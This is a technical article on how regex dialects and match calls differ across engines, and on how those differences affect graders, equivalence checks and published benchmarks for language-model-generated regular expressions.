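| `\h` | error | a space or tab | the letter h | error | undefined | undefined |
| `a++` | a's, possessive | a's, possessive | error | error | undefined | the text `a++` |
| `(a)\1` | aa | aa | aa | aa | undefined | error |
| `(?<=a)b` | b after an a | b after an a | b after an a | b after an a | undefined | the text `(?<=a)b` |

### Patterns that compile in only one dialect

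The last row contains a lookbehind, which checks the text before the current position without consuming it. Python, PCRE2 and JavaScript all support lookbehinds, but they allow different things inside them. Suppose a model has to find an amount that follows "USD" and some spaces:

| Pattern | Spaces allowed | Python | PCRE2 | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(?<=USD )[0-9]+` | one | compiles | compiles | compiles |
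| `(?<=USD {1,3})[0-9]+` | one to three | error | compiles | compiles |
| `(?<=USD +)[0-9]+` | one or more | error | error | compiles |

EPFL, a Swiss university, describes the same limits in a post about adding lookbehind to Rust's regex library. PCRE requires lookbehinds to have a bounded length, and Python requires them to have a fixed length. PCRE2 versions before 10.43 also reject the pattern in the middle row.

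Named groups are a more common problem. Python writes a group called "year" as `(?P<year>[0-9]{4})`, and JavaScript writes it as `(?<year>[0-9]{4})`. Each rejects the other's form. PCRE2 accepts both because it follows Perl and adds some syntax from Python, .NET and the Oniguruma library where it doesn't conflict. A PCRE2 grader would therefore pass either form, including the one that fails in the target dialect. A task that needs only a yes-or-no answer doesn't need group names, so the prompt can ask for patterns without them.

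### Symbols that turn into ordinary text

JavaScript without the `u` or `v` flag treats `\A` and `\Z` as the letters A and Z. In *Why Aren't Regular Expressions a Lingua Franca?*, Davis, Michael and colleagues (2019) found 31 JavaScript packages that used this notation, probably because their developers wanted anchors.

The five-digit check from earlier sections fails similarly under POSIX basic syntax, where `^[0-9]{5}$` means one digit followed by the three characters `{5}`. It rejects 12345 and accepts `7{5}`, so a grader that calls `grep` without `-E` would fail almost every correct answer. Even with `-E`, `^\d{5}$` matches "ddddd" in GNU grep, because POSIX does not define `\d` and GNU grep treats it as the letter d. Since version 3.8, it also prints a warning about the stray backslash.

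This kind of error is usually easy to find in an allowlist, because the pattern rejects nearly everything and the first legitimate user runs into it. Testing one string that should match, using the target's dialect, would have caught it earlier. In a blocklist, the error may go unnoticed. If a JavaScript site uses `\Aadmin\Z` to stop people from registering the name "admin", the pattern never matches that name and the site allows it.

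The `{,8}` in the table is harder to spot because it looks like a normal repetition. In Python, leaving out the lower bound sets it to zero, so `^[a-z]{,8}$` accepts up to eight letters. In JavaScript, the same pattern accepts strings such as `q{,8}`. `{0,8}` means zero to eight repetitions in Python, JavaScript, PCRE2 and POSIX extended syntax.

### Symbols with another meaning

`[[:digit:]]` is the POSIX way to write "one digit", and PCRE2 also supports it. In Python, the first closing bracket ends the class, which contains `[`, `:`, d, i, g and t, and the second closing bracket is ordinary text. The pattern therefore accepts `d]` and rejects 5. Python has printed a warning about such classes since version 3.7, but it still compiles them. Without flags, JavaScript matches the same strings as Python. With the `v` flag, which allows one class inside another, the pattern matches one character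 from `:`, d, i, g and t.

Python and JavaScript also parse `[]` differently. According to Python's documentation, `[]()[{}]` matches any one bracket, brace or parenthesis, because a `]` at the start of a class stands for itself. JavaScript closes the class at once, so it parses the same pattern as an empty class, an empty group and a class of two braces. The pattern never matches because no character belongs to an empty class, but it compiles without an error, even with the `u` flag.

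Backslashes before punctuation cause trouble in GNU tools. In Python and PCRE2 a backslash before a punctuation mark gives the mark itself, so cautious programmers, and models trained on their code, add backslashes freely. GNU's regex library gives some of these pairs a special meaning:

- `\<` matches the start of a word. `\<script` looks for `<script` in Python, but in `grep -E` it also finds "the script failed".
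- `\'` matches the very end of the text, as OpenSSF notes in its survey of anchors. `it\'s` matches "it's" in Python and can never match in the GNU library, because an s would have to follow the end.

Davis and colleagues list two more cases from Ruby, where `\h` matches a hexadecimal digit and `a{2}?` makes the pair of a's optional. In Python, PCRE2 and JavaScript, a question mark after a count only makes the match as short as possible. `\Aa{2}?\z` therefore matches the empty string in Ruby but not in PCRE2.

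### Agreed meanings that give different results

Two engines can use a symbol for the same purpose and still accept different strings, as happens with backreferences. Suppose the task is to accept a lowercase word, either bare or inside matching quotes, and the model outputs `^(['"])?[a-z]+\1$`. The group captures the opening quote if there is one, and `\1` requires the same character at the end.

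| String | Python | PCRE2 | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| `"name"` | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| `"name` | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| `name` | rejects | rejects | accepts |

With the bare word, the group takes no part in the match. A backreference to such a group fails in Python and, by default, in PCRE2, but matches the empty string in JavaScript. A JavaScript grader would therefore give this answer full reward, yet the pattern would reject every unquoted word in a Python program. Moving the question mark inside the group, as in `^(['"]?)[a-z]+\1$`, fixes this. The group then always takes part in the match, capturing an empty string if there is no quote, and all three engines give the same result.

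Loops add another difference. *Formal Verification for JavaScript Regular Expressions* (2025), which gives a machine-checked account of how JavaScript matches, names two features that other backtracking languages may lack. JavaScript clears the captured groups each time a loop starts again, and it has a special rule for loops that can match nothing. The pattern `^(?:(a)|b)+\1$` shows the effect of clearing:

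1. On `ab`, the first pass through the loop captures a, and the second matches b.
2. Python keeps the captured a, needs another a at the end, and rejects the string. JavaScript has cleared the group, so `\1` matches nothing and the string passes.
3. On `aba`, Python can stop the loop after b and match the last a with `\1`, so it accepts. JavaScript rejects, because after b the group is empty and one character remains.

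Few tasks need such a pattern, but a grader that runs randomly generated patterns, like those in Lacombe and colleagues' task suite, may have to run one if the generator allows backreferences.

### How versions change the result

A new version can move a pattern from one kind of difference to another. Python 3.5 read an unknown escape such as `\h` as the letter itself, and version 3.6 made such escapes errors. Later versions gave some symbols a meaning:

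| Python version | `\p{N}` | `\h` | `a++` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | the text `p{N}` | the letter h | error |
| 3.6 to 3.10 | error | error | error |
| 3.11 to 3.15 | error | error | a's, possessive |
| In development | any numeric character | error | a's, possessive |

The last row comes from Python's development documentation, which marks `\p{...}` as new in the next version. The Python 3.15 release notes list the new name `prefixmatch` but no change to the dialect.

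The development version also lets a pattern subtract one class from another, so `[a-z--[aeiou]]` will match a lowercase consonant. Python 3.15 compiles the same pattern with a warning but treats the last bracket as ordinary text, so the pattern can't match a letter on its own. A grader on the development version would therefore accept lowercase consonants that a target on 3.15 would reject. `[[:digit:]]` will keep its odd Python meaning, because an opening bracket at the start of a class remains an ordinary character.

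In Python 3.14, `\B`, which matches any position that isn't a word boundary, began matching in an empty string, as it already did in PCRE2 and JavaScript. `^\B$` therefore matches the empty string in Python 3.14 but not in 3.13, and neither version raises an error or warning.

JavaScript's regex dialect changes even faster. *A Coq Mechanization of JavaScript Regular Expression Semantics* (De Santo, Barrière and Pit-Claudel, 2024) reports dozens of edits a year to the regex part of the specification. Because of these changes, Mozilla stopped developing its own regex engine and adopted Irregexp, the one in V8. A grader can therefore test the engine family used by both Chrome and Firefox by running the regex in Node.js, which also uses V8, but Safari still has its own engine.

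### Longest match and first alternative

POSIX and the backtracking engines also differ in which match they return when several are possible. Both choose the match that starts earliest. Among matches with the same start, POSIX requires the longest, while Python, PCRE2 and JavaScript return the first one they find when trying the alternatives from left to right.

In the earlier example of `a|ab` on the string `ab`, POSIX therefore returns `ab`, while a backtracking engine returns `a`. With GNU grep, `grep -oE 'a|ab'` prints `ab`, and `grep -oP 'a|ab'`, which uses PCRE, prints `a`.

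For a search that only checks whether the pattern matches, this makes no difference, because both engines find a match. The same is true with anchors. Given `^(a|ab)$`, a backtracking engine goes back and tries `ab`, as it does in a full match. Any pattern built only from sequences, alternatives and repetition gives the same yes-or-no result under both rules. Çakar, Lee and Davis (2026), in *Towards the Systematic Testing of Regular Expression Engines*, use a related fact to test engines. They swap two alternatives and check that the engine still reports a match, but they don't require it to return the same text.

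The dialect can change what a pattern extracts. Suppose a model must pull a version number out of a line and answers `[0-9]+|[0-9]+\.[0-9]+`. On "release 3.14", POSIX extracts 3.14 and Python extracts 3. A grader that checks only for a match passes the pattern in either dialect. Putting the longer alternative first gives 3.14 in both.

Two dialects can match the same text but capture different groups. `(a|ab)(c|bcd)(d*)` matches all of `abcd` in both Python and POSIX, but the groups capture `a`, `bcd` and an empty string in Python, and `ab`, `c` and `d` in POSIX. This difference matters only if the target uses the groups.

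The choice does change a yes-or-no verdict in two situations. One is when a program tests for a full match by comparing the match's length with the string's length. This test is reliable under POSIX, which returns the longest match from the start and so finds one that covers the whole string if it exists. If a developer translates the program from C to Python using `re.match`, it will have the fault described earlier and reject `ab` when the pattern is `a|ab`.

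Atomic groups, written `(?>...)`, keep their first successful match and never go back to try another. In PCRE2 and in Python from 3.11, `(?>a|ab)c` rejects `abc` because the group matches `a`, the next character is `b`, and the engine can't go back to try `ab`. `(?>ab|a)c` accepts the same string. POSIX has no atomic groups, so a developer who ports the pattern has to use an ordinary group, and `(a|ab)c` accepts `abc` whichever alternative comes first. Possessive repetition also prevents backtracking. `a++a` can never match, because `a++` matches every `a` and never backtracks to leave one for the final `a`. In the version of Rust's regex library that Davis and colleagues tested, the second plus sign was an ordinary repetition, so the pattern matched `aa`.

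### How often real patterns disagree

The 2019 study by Davis and colleagues is still the main measurement of these differences. They collected 537,806 different patterns from 193,524 open-source projects in JavaScript, Java, PHP, Python, Ruby, Go, Perl and Rust. For each pattern, they ran five test-string generators, with a target of 10,000 strings from each within ten seconds. The median pattern had 2,410 distinct strings. They searched each string in every language that could compile the pattern, and recorded whether the pattern matched, which text it matched and what the groups captured.

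| Difference found on at least one string | Patterns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any difference | 82,582 | 15.4% |
| Languages disagree on whether there is a match | 43,417 | 8.1% |
| They agree on that but match different text | 22,597 | 4.2% |
| They match the same text but fill the groups differently | 40,457 | 7.5% |

The last three rows add up to more than 15.4% because a pattern can show one kind of difference on one string and another kind on the next.

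The 8.1% of patterns that match in some languages but not others matter most for a pass-or-fail grader, which checks only whether a pattern matched. Another 7.3% differ only in the matched text or the capture groups. These would get the same score in every language, but they can still fail in code that extracts text.

The 8.1% figure counts a pattern if any two of the eight languages disagreed on any of its strings. The chance that a Python grader and a JavaScript target disagree is lower, because a single pair of languages disagrees less often. Java, Go and Rust, for example, mostly agreed with one another. A grader with ten test strings would also expose far fewer of the disagreements than a study with thousands per pattern.

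The figure is too low in other respects. It leaves out compile errors, and only 76% of the patterns were valid in all eight languages. Excluding Rust raises that to 88%. The study used only default flags because the eight languages have about 20 flags between them, too many to test in combination. It also used only searches, so it doesn't cover a grader that requires a full match while the target searches.

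The most surprising omission from the study's list of causes is that `$` can match before a final newline, which it does in Python, PHP, Perl and Java but not in JavaScript, Go or Rust. The list includes Ruby's `^`, which matches at the start of every line, and a disagreement over whether Java's `$` matches before a final carriage return. The listed causes explain about 98% of the 82,582 patterns with a difference, leaving 1,846 unexplained. Patterns that end in `$` are far more common than that, so the string generators probably seldom put a newline after an otherwise valid string. If so, a study that added such strings would find a good deal more than 8.1%.

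No later study seems to have repeated the measurement on current versions, and several entries in the original study's table of causes are out of date. Its Python column describes version 3.5.2, which still treated `\h` and `\p{N}` as literal text. A new run would find fewer silent differences and more compile errors for Python.

Even specialists get the details wrong. Çakar and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2019 study, illustrate its findings with three examples. They write that `\h` matches the letter h in Java, but the study's table lists it as matching whitespace there. They also write that the inner group of `((a*)+)` captures "aa" in Python, but the table lists an empty string. Running the pattern in the target's engine is safer than looking it up. Davis and colleagues reached the same conclusion because more than half of the unusual behaviors they found were missing from the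 language's documentation.

Engine developers already run patterns through several engines to find bugs. Çakar and colleagues surveyed 22 engines and found that 11 are tested this way. The method produces many false alarms, because most disagreements come from intended differences between dialects. A grader's developer wants to find those disagreements, so the method suits grader developers better than engine developers.

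Of the 158 professional developers in the 2019 survey, 47% said the programming language did not affect how they designed a regex, and only 21% were sure they had never reused one across languages. Models learn from the code that such developers publish, so a model's pattern may well mix dialects even when the prompt names one.

### When the target cannot compile the pattern

The definition of A(p, s) in the first section treats a pattern that doesn't compile as accepting no strings. This is correct for the engine, but the program that calls the engine may handle the compile error by accepting every input.

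The safest outcome is an exception that stops the program. Python raises `PatternError`, known as `re.error` before version 3.13. JavaScript throws a `SyntaxError`. If a JavaScript pattern is written between slashes, as in `/a++/`, the engine throws the error when it loads the file, and none of the code in the file runs.

Some programs skip the check when the regex is invalid. If an HTML form field has an invalid `pattern` attribute, the browser ignores the attribute and the field accepts any text. A Python program also skips the check if it catches the exception and carries on.

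In other programs the error looks like an ordinary result. PHP's `preg_match` returns 1 for a match, 0 for no match and `false` for an error, along with a warning that a live site usually hides. What follows depends on how the developer wrote the test:

| PHP code | Purpose | Result if the pattern doesn't compile |
|---|---|---|
| `if (!preg_match($p, $s)) reject();` | allowlist | rejects everything |
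| `if (preg_match($p, $s) === 0) reject();` | allowlist | accepts everything |
| `if (preg_match($p, $s)) reject();` | blocklist | accepts everything |

Shell scripts have the same weakness. `grep` exits with status 0 for a match, 1 for no match and 2 for an error, and an `if` treats both 1 and 2 as false. A blocklist built this way lets every string through when the pattern is invalid.

A library may also let the developer choose the engine. Pydantic, a widely used Python library for checking data, doesn't use Python's engine by default. camillol (2024), in *Add regex_engine="python-re" if regex uses lookaround*, explains that Pydantic 2 uses Rust's linear-time regex implementation, which supports neither lookaround (lookahead and lookbehind) nor backreferences. According to the Rust regex crate's documentation, it lacks these features because nobody knows how to implement them efficiently.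 In return, the time for a search grows at most with the length of the pattern multiplied by the length of the string, so an attacker can't freeze a server with a crafted input.

Suppose the task is to write a regex that accepts five digits that don't begin with 000, for use in a Pydantic model (a Python class that lists fields and the rules for each). The language model answers `^(?!000)[0-9]{5}$`, where `(?!000)` is a negative lookahead. A grader that calls Python's `re` gives it full reward, but Pydantic raises a `SchemaError` when the program defines the class, before any data arrives. The failure is visible and lets no bad input through, but the answer is useless as it stands.

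The same task has a solution without lookahead, `^([1-9][0-9]{4}|0[1-9][0-9]{3}|00[1-9][0-9]{2})$`, which compiles in both engines. It is 48 characters long, compared with 17 for the lookahead version. A Python grader with a length penalty would therefore push the policy toward the lookahead version, which Pydantic can't compile by default. Restricting the task to a small shared syntax, such as I-Regexp, would remove that incentive.

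The developer can instead set `regex_engine` to `python-re` in the class's configuration, which makes Pydantic use Python's engine. The lookahead then compiles, but the setting applies to every pattern in the class. Unlike Rust's `$`, Python's also matches just before a trailing newline, so a postcode field in the same class with the pattern `^[0-9]{5}$` would start accepting `12345\n`, which the default engine rejected. The usual Python remedy is `\Z`, but Rust's library can't compile it. From Python 3.14, `\z` works in both engines.

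The regex engine can change without the developer's knowledge. One tool that generates Pydantic models adds the `python-re` setting whenever a pattern contains lookaround, following a change by camillol merged in June 2024. A single lookahead in one field then changes the engine for the whole class. A grader for Pydantic patterns therefore has to record the `regex_engine` setting as well as the Python and Pydantic versions.

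Other libraries offer a similar choice. Since .NET 7, programs can use an engine that doesn't backtrack, though OpenSSF notes that it lacks some constructs that the default engine supports. *Crate fancy_regex* describes a Rust library that passes ordinary patterns to Rust's `regex` library and uses backtracking for lookaround and backreferences. It compiles patterns that `regex` rejects, but those patterns can take exponential time to match. A target that switches from `regex` to fancy-regex avoids an error at start-up but may run slowly in use, and a grader with short test strings is unlikely to detect the slowdown.

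## Auditing the graders and benchmarks that exist

Papers on regex generation often name the engine that ran the patterns but leave out the match call, and the prompts may name neither. Anyone who wants to interpret a published score or reuse its grader has to work out the set-up from the code, data and results.

### The audit

The match call comes first because it affects how to interpret everything else.

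1. Find the match call in the evaluation code. In a Python project, look for `search`, `match` and `fullmatch`, both as functions of `re` and as methods of compiled patterns. Look also for code that puts anchors or a group around the model's pattern.
2. Find the engine, its version and the flags. The installation instructions usually give the version, and the call that compiles the pattern shows the flags.
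3. Work out which notation the reference patterns use. A file of patterns seldom names its dialect, and the patterns may compile without complaint in the wrong one.
4. Look for code that changes the strings or the patterns before matching, such as `strip()`, `splitlines()` or a step that removes slashes and flags from the answer.
5. Read the prompt and check whether it tells the model all of this. The model has to guess whatever the prompt leaves out.

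The next check is to run every reference pattern through the grader as if a model had written it. *regexbench*, a Python package for scoring generated regexes, has an option for this. If many references fail their own tests, the grader probably uses the wrong match call or dialect. A perfect score is weaker evidence that the grader is correct, because a reference with both anchors, such as `^[0-9]{5}$`, passes ordinary tests whether the grader uses a search or a full match.

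### Grading by test strings or by equivalence

A grader can run the pattern on labeled strings, or it can test language equivalence, which means checking whether the pattern accepts exactly the same strings as a reference pattern. Comparing the text of the two patterns would be too strict, since `[0-9]+` and `[0-9][0-9]*` accept the same strings.

Test strings work with any pattern the engine can run, but they cover only a few cases. In an example from *regexbench*, `#[0-9a-f]{6}` passes every test for a color code because all the examples are lowercase. *ReSyn* shows how common such errors can be. It scored each pattern on the examples the model had seen and on a held-out set. On tasks from RegExLib, a website where users share regexes, GPT-5's patterns got all the seen examples right in 90.07% of tasks, but all the held-out ones in only 48.86%.

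An equivalence check covers every string, but it can fail a reasonable answer. In *Re(gEx|DoS)Eval*, Siddiq, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe a user who asks for a regex that detects an IP address and has only the older IPv4 format in mind. A pattern that accepts both IPv4 and IPv6 addresses satisfies the request as written but isn't equivalent to an IPv4 reference. For this reason, they also score patterns on test strings.

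### How an equivalence check works

The usual method converts each pattern into a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), a machine with a fixed set of states. The DFA reads a string one character at a time, and each character sends it to exactly one next state. It accepts the string if it finishes in an accepting state.

Suppose the reference is `a*b`, the model answers `a?b`, and strings contain only the letters a and b. Each automaton needs a "dead" state, a rejecting state that it can never leave.

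| Automaton | State | After a | After b | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | R0 (start) | R0 | R1 | no |
| Reference | R1 | dead | dead | yes |
| Model's answer | M0 (start) | M1 | M2 | no |
| Model's answer | M1 | dead | M2 | no |
| Model's answer | M2 | dead | dead | yes |

The checker now runs both automata on the same string using their product, in which each state is a pair of states, one from each automaton. Starting from the pair R0 and M0, the checker tries shorter strings first and looks for a pair in which only one state accepts.

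| String | Pair | Reference | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | R0, M0 | rejects | rejects |
| `a` | R0, M1 | rejects | rejects |
| `b` | R1, M2 | accepts | accepts |
| `aa` | R0, dead | rejects | rejects |
| `ba` | dead, dead | rejects | rejects |
| `aab` | R1, dead | accepts | rejects |

The table leaves out strings that lead to a pair already in it, such as `ab`. The search stops at `aab`, the shortest string on which the patterns differ. If it had visited every reachable pair without finding a disagreement, the patterns would be equivalent, agreeing on strings of every length. The search always ends, because three states in one machine and four in the other allow at most 12 pairs.

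Building the automata often takes the most computation. For example, `[ab]*a[ab]{20}` accepts strings whose 21st letter from the end is an a. Its DFA must distinguish every combination of the last 21 letters, so it needs 2²¹ states, or about two million.

The string the search finds is also useful as feedback. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, a teacher program checks the model's current pattern against the target language and returns strings on which they disagree. The system adds these strings to the labeled examples and asks the model for a revised pattern, up to a fixed number of rounds.

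### What the automaton leaves out

An automaton reads a whole string and then accepts or rejects it, so the comparison assumes a full match. In the earlier notation, the comparison tests whether F(p) equals F(q), not whether S(p) equals S(q). The patterns `a` and `.*a.*` accept different strings under a full match but the same strings in a search.

To compare patterns as searches, a tool can rewrite each pattern p as `.*p.*`, with a dot that also matches newlines, but it has to account for anchors. In `a|b$`, the `$` applies only to the `b`, so the rewritten pattern is `.*a.*|.*b`. In Python, `$` also matches just before a final newline, so the tool must allow an optional newline after that `b`.

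Textbook automata have no `$`. A simple tool deletes the dollar at the end of a pattern, which is correct under a full match, and then finds `^[0-9]{5}$` and `^[0-9]{5}\Z` equivalent. A Python search gives them different results on `12345\n`, so the equivalence check hides this difference, just as `re.fullmatch` does. A dollar in the middle of a pattern is a problem even under a full match. In Python, `a$\n` matches the whole of `a\n`, because the dollar matches before the final newline and `\n` then consumes it. *regexbench* returns "unsupported" for such patterns.

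Many tools also reject lookaround, although automata can represent it. *regexbench* handles most lookaheads and fixed-width lookbehinds. However, no algorithm can decide equivalence for every pattern that contains backreferences, so a benchmark has to choose how to count undecided comparisons. In *regexbench*'s sample output, a model scores 56.2% if they count as failures and 74.9% if they are excluded.

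Checkers also differ on what shorthand classes match. Python's `\d` matches digits from many scripts, so *regexbench* reports that `\d` and `[0-9]` differ and gives an Arabic digit three as proof. *ReSyn* formally defines `\d` as only the ten ASCII digits. Suppose a task asks for five ASCII digits and the reference is `\d{5}`. A check that follows Python would reject `[0-9]{5}`, even though it is the better answer. If that check were used as a reward, it would train the policy to copy the reference's mistake.

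Even a tool that closely follows one engine can become outdated when that engine changes. According to its documentation, *regexbench* treats `\B` as failing on the empty string because Python does. Python did so through version 3.13, but in 3.14 `\B` matches the empty string.

### Equivalence as a training reward

Early neural models for regex writing learned to reproduce the text of the reference pattern, so training penalized correct patterns that were written differently. In 2018 Zhong and colleagues addressed this with SemRegex, which used reinforcement learning to reward patterns for accepting the right strings, as judged by DFA equivalence or test strings.

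Exact comparison was slow, so Park and colleagues replaced it in SoftRegex (2019) with a neural network that estimates whether two patterns are equivalent ("softened regex equivalence" in the paper's title). This made training faster, but a policy could in principle learn to write patterns that the network wrongly scores as equivalent. TransRegex (2021) also rewarded the model for writing valid regexes, as Siddiq and colleagues explain in their survey.

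A model cannot learn to anchor its patterns from a reward based on automaton equivalence under full matching, because `[0-9]{5}` and `^[0-9]{5}$` get the same reward. The equivalence check does prevent one exploit that test strings allow. A pattern that only lists the positive examples can pass the test strings, but it is not equivalent to the reference.

### Re(gEx|DoS)Eval

Siddiq and colleagues collected 4,128 regexes from RegExLib in August 2023. They removed entries with missing information, unclear descriptions or wrong patterns, which left 1,001. The remaining regexes had about four example strings each, so they wrote more by hand until nearly every task had at least 13 positive and 12 negative examples. They then dropped every regex that failed its enlarged test suite, leaving 762 tasks.

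The *Re(gEx|DoS)Eval* paper names Python's `re` as the engine but doesn't say which matching function it calls. According to the code repository, the script `Compilation.py` compiles the patterns and runs the tests, so an auditor should look there. When *regexbench* ran the reference patterns on their own tests, all of them passed under a search but only 94.0% passed under a full match. A grader that used a full match would mark 46 reference answers as wrong, which is a strong clue that the benchmark doesn't use one.

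The researchers had already removed references that failed their tests. A full match would have removed the 46 too, so they must have used a search, or possibly a prefix match, which *regexbench* did not measure.

A full match never accepts a string that a search would reject, so the 46 references must fail on positives with extra text around the match, not on negatives. The 6% measures only the effect on the references. A model's score could fall by more, or it could rise because a full match has the same effect as adding the anchors the model left out.

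The repository's instructions install Python 3.9.4, which is too old for possessive quantifiers and `\z`.

The prompts give the model little help in avoiding these mismatches. For the GPT models, the researchers added only "Generate a regex for this description:" to each task. About 11.6% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's patterns failed to parse, and some of those may have been valid in another dialect. The researchers also wrote a refined version of each prompt, with three positive examples and two negative ones, but examples don't always show whether the pattern will be used for a full match or a search. One task asks for a number such as 1, 1.1 or 0.1 and gives 01 as a negative example. `[1-9]?[0-9](\.[0-9])?` is correct under a full match, but a search accepts 01 because it finds the 0. To be correct under both, the pattern needs anchors, which the prompt never mentions.

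The benchmark's equivalence scores have a separate problem, which is that they contradict its other published results. With the original prompts, 33.9% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers were identical to the reference, but only 19.2% of tasks had at least one equivalent pattern among ten attempts. An identical pattern is always equivalent, so the second figure should be at least as high as the first. The separate Java tool that checked equivalence must have missed many identical pairs, probably because it could not process their syntax.

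Siddiq and colleagues note that more answers passed the tests than were equivalent to the reference, and conclude that different regexes can solve the same problem. This is true in general, but the faulty comparison accounts for part of the gap, so the equivalence scores don't reliably measure its size.

### Reference patterns that Python misreads

Older research used KB13 and NL-RX, two collections of English descriptions paired with regexes. Their patterns look like ordinary regexes but use the notation of dk.brics.automaton, a Java library for automata, in which an ampersand means intersection (both conditions must hold) and a tilde means complement (anything except what follows). Python compiles both symbols as literal characters. The table shows the complete strings that some patterns accept.

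| Pattern | In dk.brics.automaton | In Python's `re` |
|---|---|---|
| `([0-9])&([0-4])` | a digit from 0 to 4 | three characters, such as `7&3` |
| `(a)&(b)` | nothing | `a&b` |
| `~(abc)` | every string except `abc` | `~abc` |
| `@` | any string | `@` |
| `#` | nothing | `#` |

*regexbench* found ampersands in 22.8% of KB13's patterns and 27.3% of NL-RX's, and tildes in 7.6% and 17.2%, respectively. A grader that runs these patterns as references in Python would use a wrong answer key for many tasks without raising an error.

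The collections also depart from their own notation. In dk.brics.automaton, `\b` means the letter b, but KB13 pairs `.*\b[A-Za-z]*er\b.*` with a description of lines that contain words ending in "er". That description makes sense only if `\b` is a word boundary, so *regexbench* deliberately treats it as one here, contrary to the library's rule. An auditor should compare a few patterns with their descriptions instead of trusting the name of the notation.

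A model that writes Python regexes has to express intersection differently from the old notation. For a string with both a vowel and a digit, the old notation allows `(.*[aeiou].*)&(.*[0-9].*)`, while a Python programmer would probably write `(?=.*[aeiou]).*[0-9].*`. To accept the Python version, an equivalence grader must parse the reference in one dialect and the answer in another, and support lookahead.

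This mismatch probably affected a published result. One of the models that Siddiq and colleagues tested was T5, a small language model, fine-tuned on KB13. They ran its patterns in Python's `re`, which interprets KB13's notation differently, and with the original prompts the model solved 0.1% of tasks in ten attempts. The notation can explain only some of the failures, because Python could not parse 62.68% of the model's patterns, and ampersands and tildes do not cause parsing errors.

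### RegexCompositionBench

*Is Reuse All You Need?* takes most of its benchmark tasks from working software. The researchers modified the Java, JavaScript and Python runtimes to record which strings programs passed to their regexes. These recordings, together with regexes from RegExLib, produced 55,137 tasks. The recorded strings are realistic, but their labels may depend on the language they came from. In JavaScript, `^\d{5}$` doesn't match `12345\n`, but it does with Python's `re.search`, so a Python grader could mark a JavaScript program's own regex wrong.

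The researchers' sample had 5,608 full-match suites (those with a fully matched positive string) and 5,434 partial-match suites. They tested nine language models, several programs that construct regexes by search, and a tool that picks existing regexes from a database. The table shows the average share of test strings that the best method of each kind classified correctly.

| Method | Full-match tasks | Partial-match tasks |
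|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, an OpenAI model | 97.11% | 74.88% |
| RFixer, a regex repair program | 88.00% | 55.88% |
| Reuse from a database | 98.11% | 65.13% |

The 22-point gap for o3-mini shows that a benchmark's mix of full and partial tasks can change its headline score a great deal. It does not measure the effect of switching the grader from one match call to the other, because the two groups contain different tasks. The partial-match tasks may be harder, and the researchers point out that they require a model to understand both the surrounding text and the part to find. RFixer and the reuse tool dropped even more, by about 32 and 33 points, and a misread prompt cannot explain those drops because neither tool takes a language-model prompt. Measuring the effect of the match call alone would require scoring the same patterns on the same tasks under both calls, as *regexbench* did with the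 references of the RegExLib benchmark.

A pattern that misclassifies some strings still gets partial credit, so these percentages are not pass rates either. Each o3-mini figure averages three patterns per task (one strict, one loose and one in between), and the model had up to three chances to correct its mistakes. A stricter measure counts the tasks on which a method's patterns averaged more than 95% accuracy. The o3-mini patterns passed that threshold on 95.3% of full-match tasks and 63.6% of partial-match tasks, so the gap would probably be wider under a grader with all-or-nothing rewards.

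The researchers also compared each answer with the developer's own regex. They generated strings from both patterns, including some just outside the permitted characters, and measured how often the patterns agreed. On full-match tasks, o3-mini averaged 0.65 out of 1, although it scored 97% on the test strings. The generated strings are designed to test the edges of each pattern, so ordinary input would cause fewer disagreements. Still, the test strings evidently leave a lot of room for patterns that pass but accept the wrong input.

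### ReSyn

*ReSyn* assumes a full match, but this appears only in an appendix table of rules for simplifying regexes. One rule removes anchors from the start and end of a pattern "in full-match evaluation settings". The researchers use these rules to convert collected regexes to a standard form before training and testing.

Some of the rules change more than the appearance:

- Removing the anchors from `^[0-9]{5}$` leaves `[0-9]{5}`, which a searching program would apply far too loosely. A model trained on such patterns never learns to write anchors, so its output needs a target that requires a full match.
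- The rules cap upper limits on repetition at ten. `[0-9]{1,16}` becomes `[0-9]{1,10}`, and the new reference rejects longer numbers that the original author meant to accept.
- Possessive repetition becomes ordinary repetition. `a*+a` never matches anything, but the rewritten `a*a` accepts one or more a's.

The researchers also discard patterns with lookaround or backreferences. The benchmark therefore contains simplified versions of real regexes, and a good score on it is no evidence that a model handles anchors, newlines or lookaround correctly.

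Regexes are selected for the dataset using Python's `re`, while the prompt for the general-purpose models specifies RE2. The prompt is unusually detailed, stating that the dot matches newlines and that `\s` must not match a vertical tab, but it does not specify the match call. Naming RE2 does not settle which call is meant, because according to Google's documentation, the library has two basic matching operators, and only `RE2::FullMatch` requires the pattern to match the entire text.

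The full-match rule could affect the comparison with GPT-5, which had to infer it from examples, while the specialized system was trained on data built for it. On RegExLib tasks, the specialized system got all held-out strings right in 50.29% of cases and GPT-5 in 48.86%. This is a difference of about 25 of 1,752 tasks, so it could reverse if GPT-5 misinterpreted the rule on a few dozen of them. Such errors are much less likely to reverse the specialized system's lead on another benchmark, 89.52% to 60.78%.

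The negative strings cause a further problem, which the researchers themselves report. In one task the target accepts one or two digits, optionally followed by a comma and one to three more digits, or else a single control character. A simplified version of their system produced `\d?\d?[\,\x7f]?(\d{3})?`, which wrongly accepts the empty string and wrongly rejects `1,2`. Yet it scored 90.45 out of 100 on a measure of agreement with the labels, while the full system scored 81.65 with a correctly structured pattern. Random edits to valid strings had produced too few negatives that would expose the malformed pattern.

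### A public training environment

The regex task from Lacombe and colleagues is part of a public environment for reinforcement learning, so an unclear set-up there affects training as well as measurement. The appendix that describes the task names no engine, match call or flags. An auditor can still narrow them down by running the sample answer from the first section, `(([9-a])+?)`, on all the printed strings:

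| Set-up in Python | Negatives wrongly accepted |
|---|---|
| Search, no flags | `7^`, `7Ts`, `Í9.` |
| Prefix match, no flags | none |
| Full match, no flags | none |
| Full match, ignoring case | `o` |

If the sample answer is supposed to earn full reward, the grader does not use a search or ignore case. The example is consistent with either a prefix match or a full match. The way the generator samples positives suggests a full match, but a developer should confirm this in the scoring code before training.

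The regex engine also affects the scores, because the random targets can contain `\w` and one of the printed strings contains the letter Í. Python's `\w` matches Í, but JavaScript's does not. If a developer moved the scoring from Python to JavaScript without generating new labels, some correct answers would lose reward.

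## Testing a grader against the deployment target and repairing it

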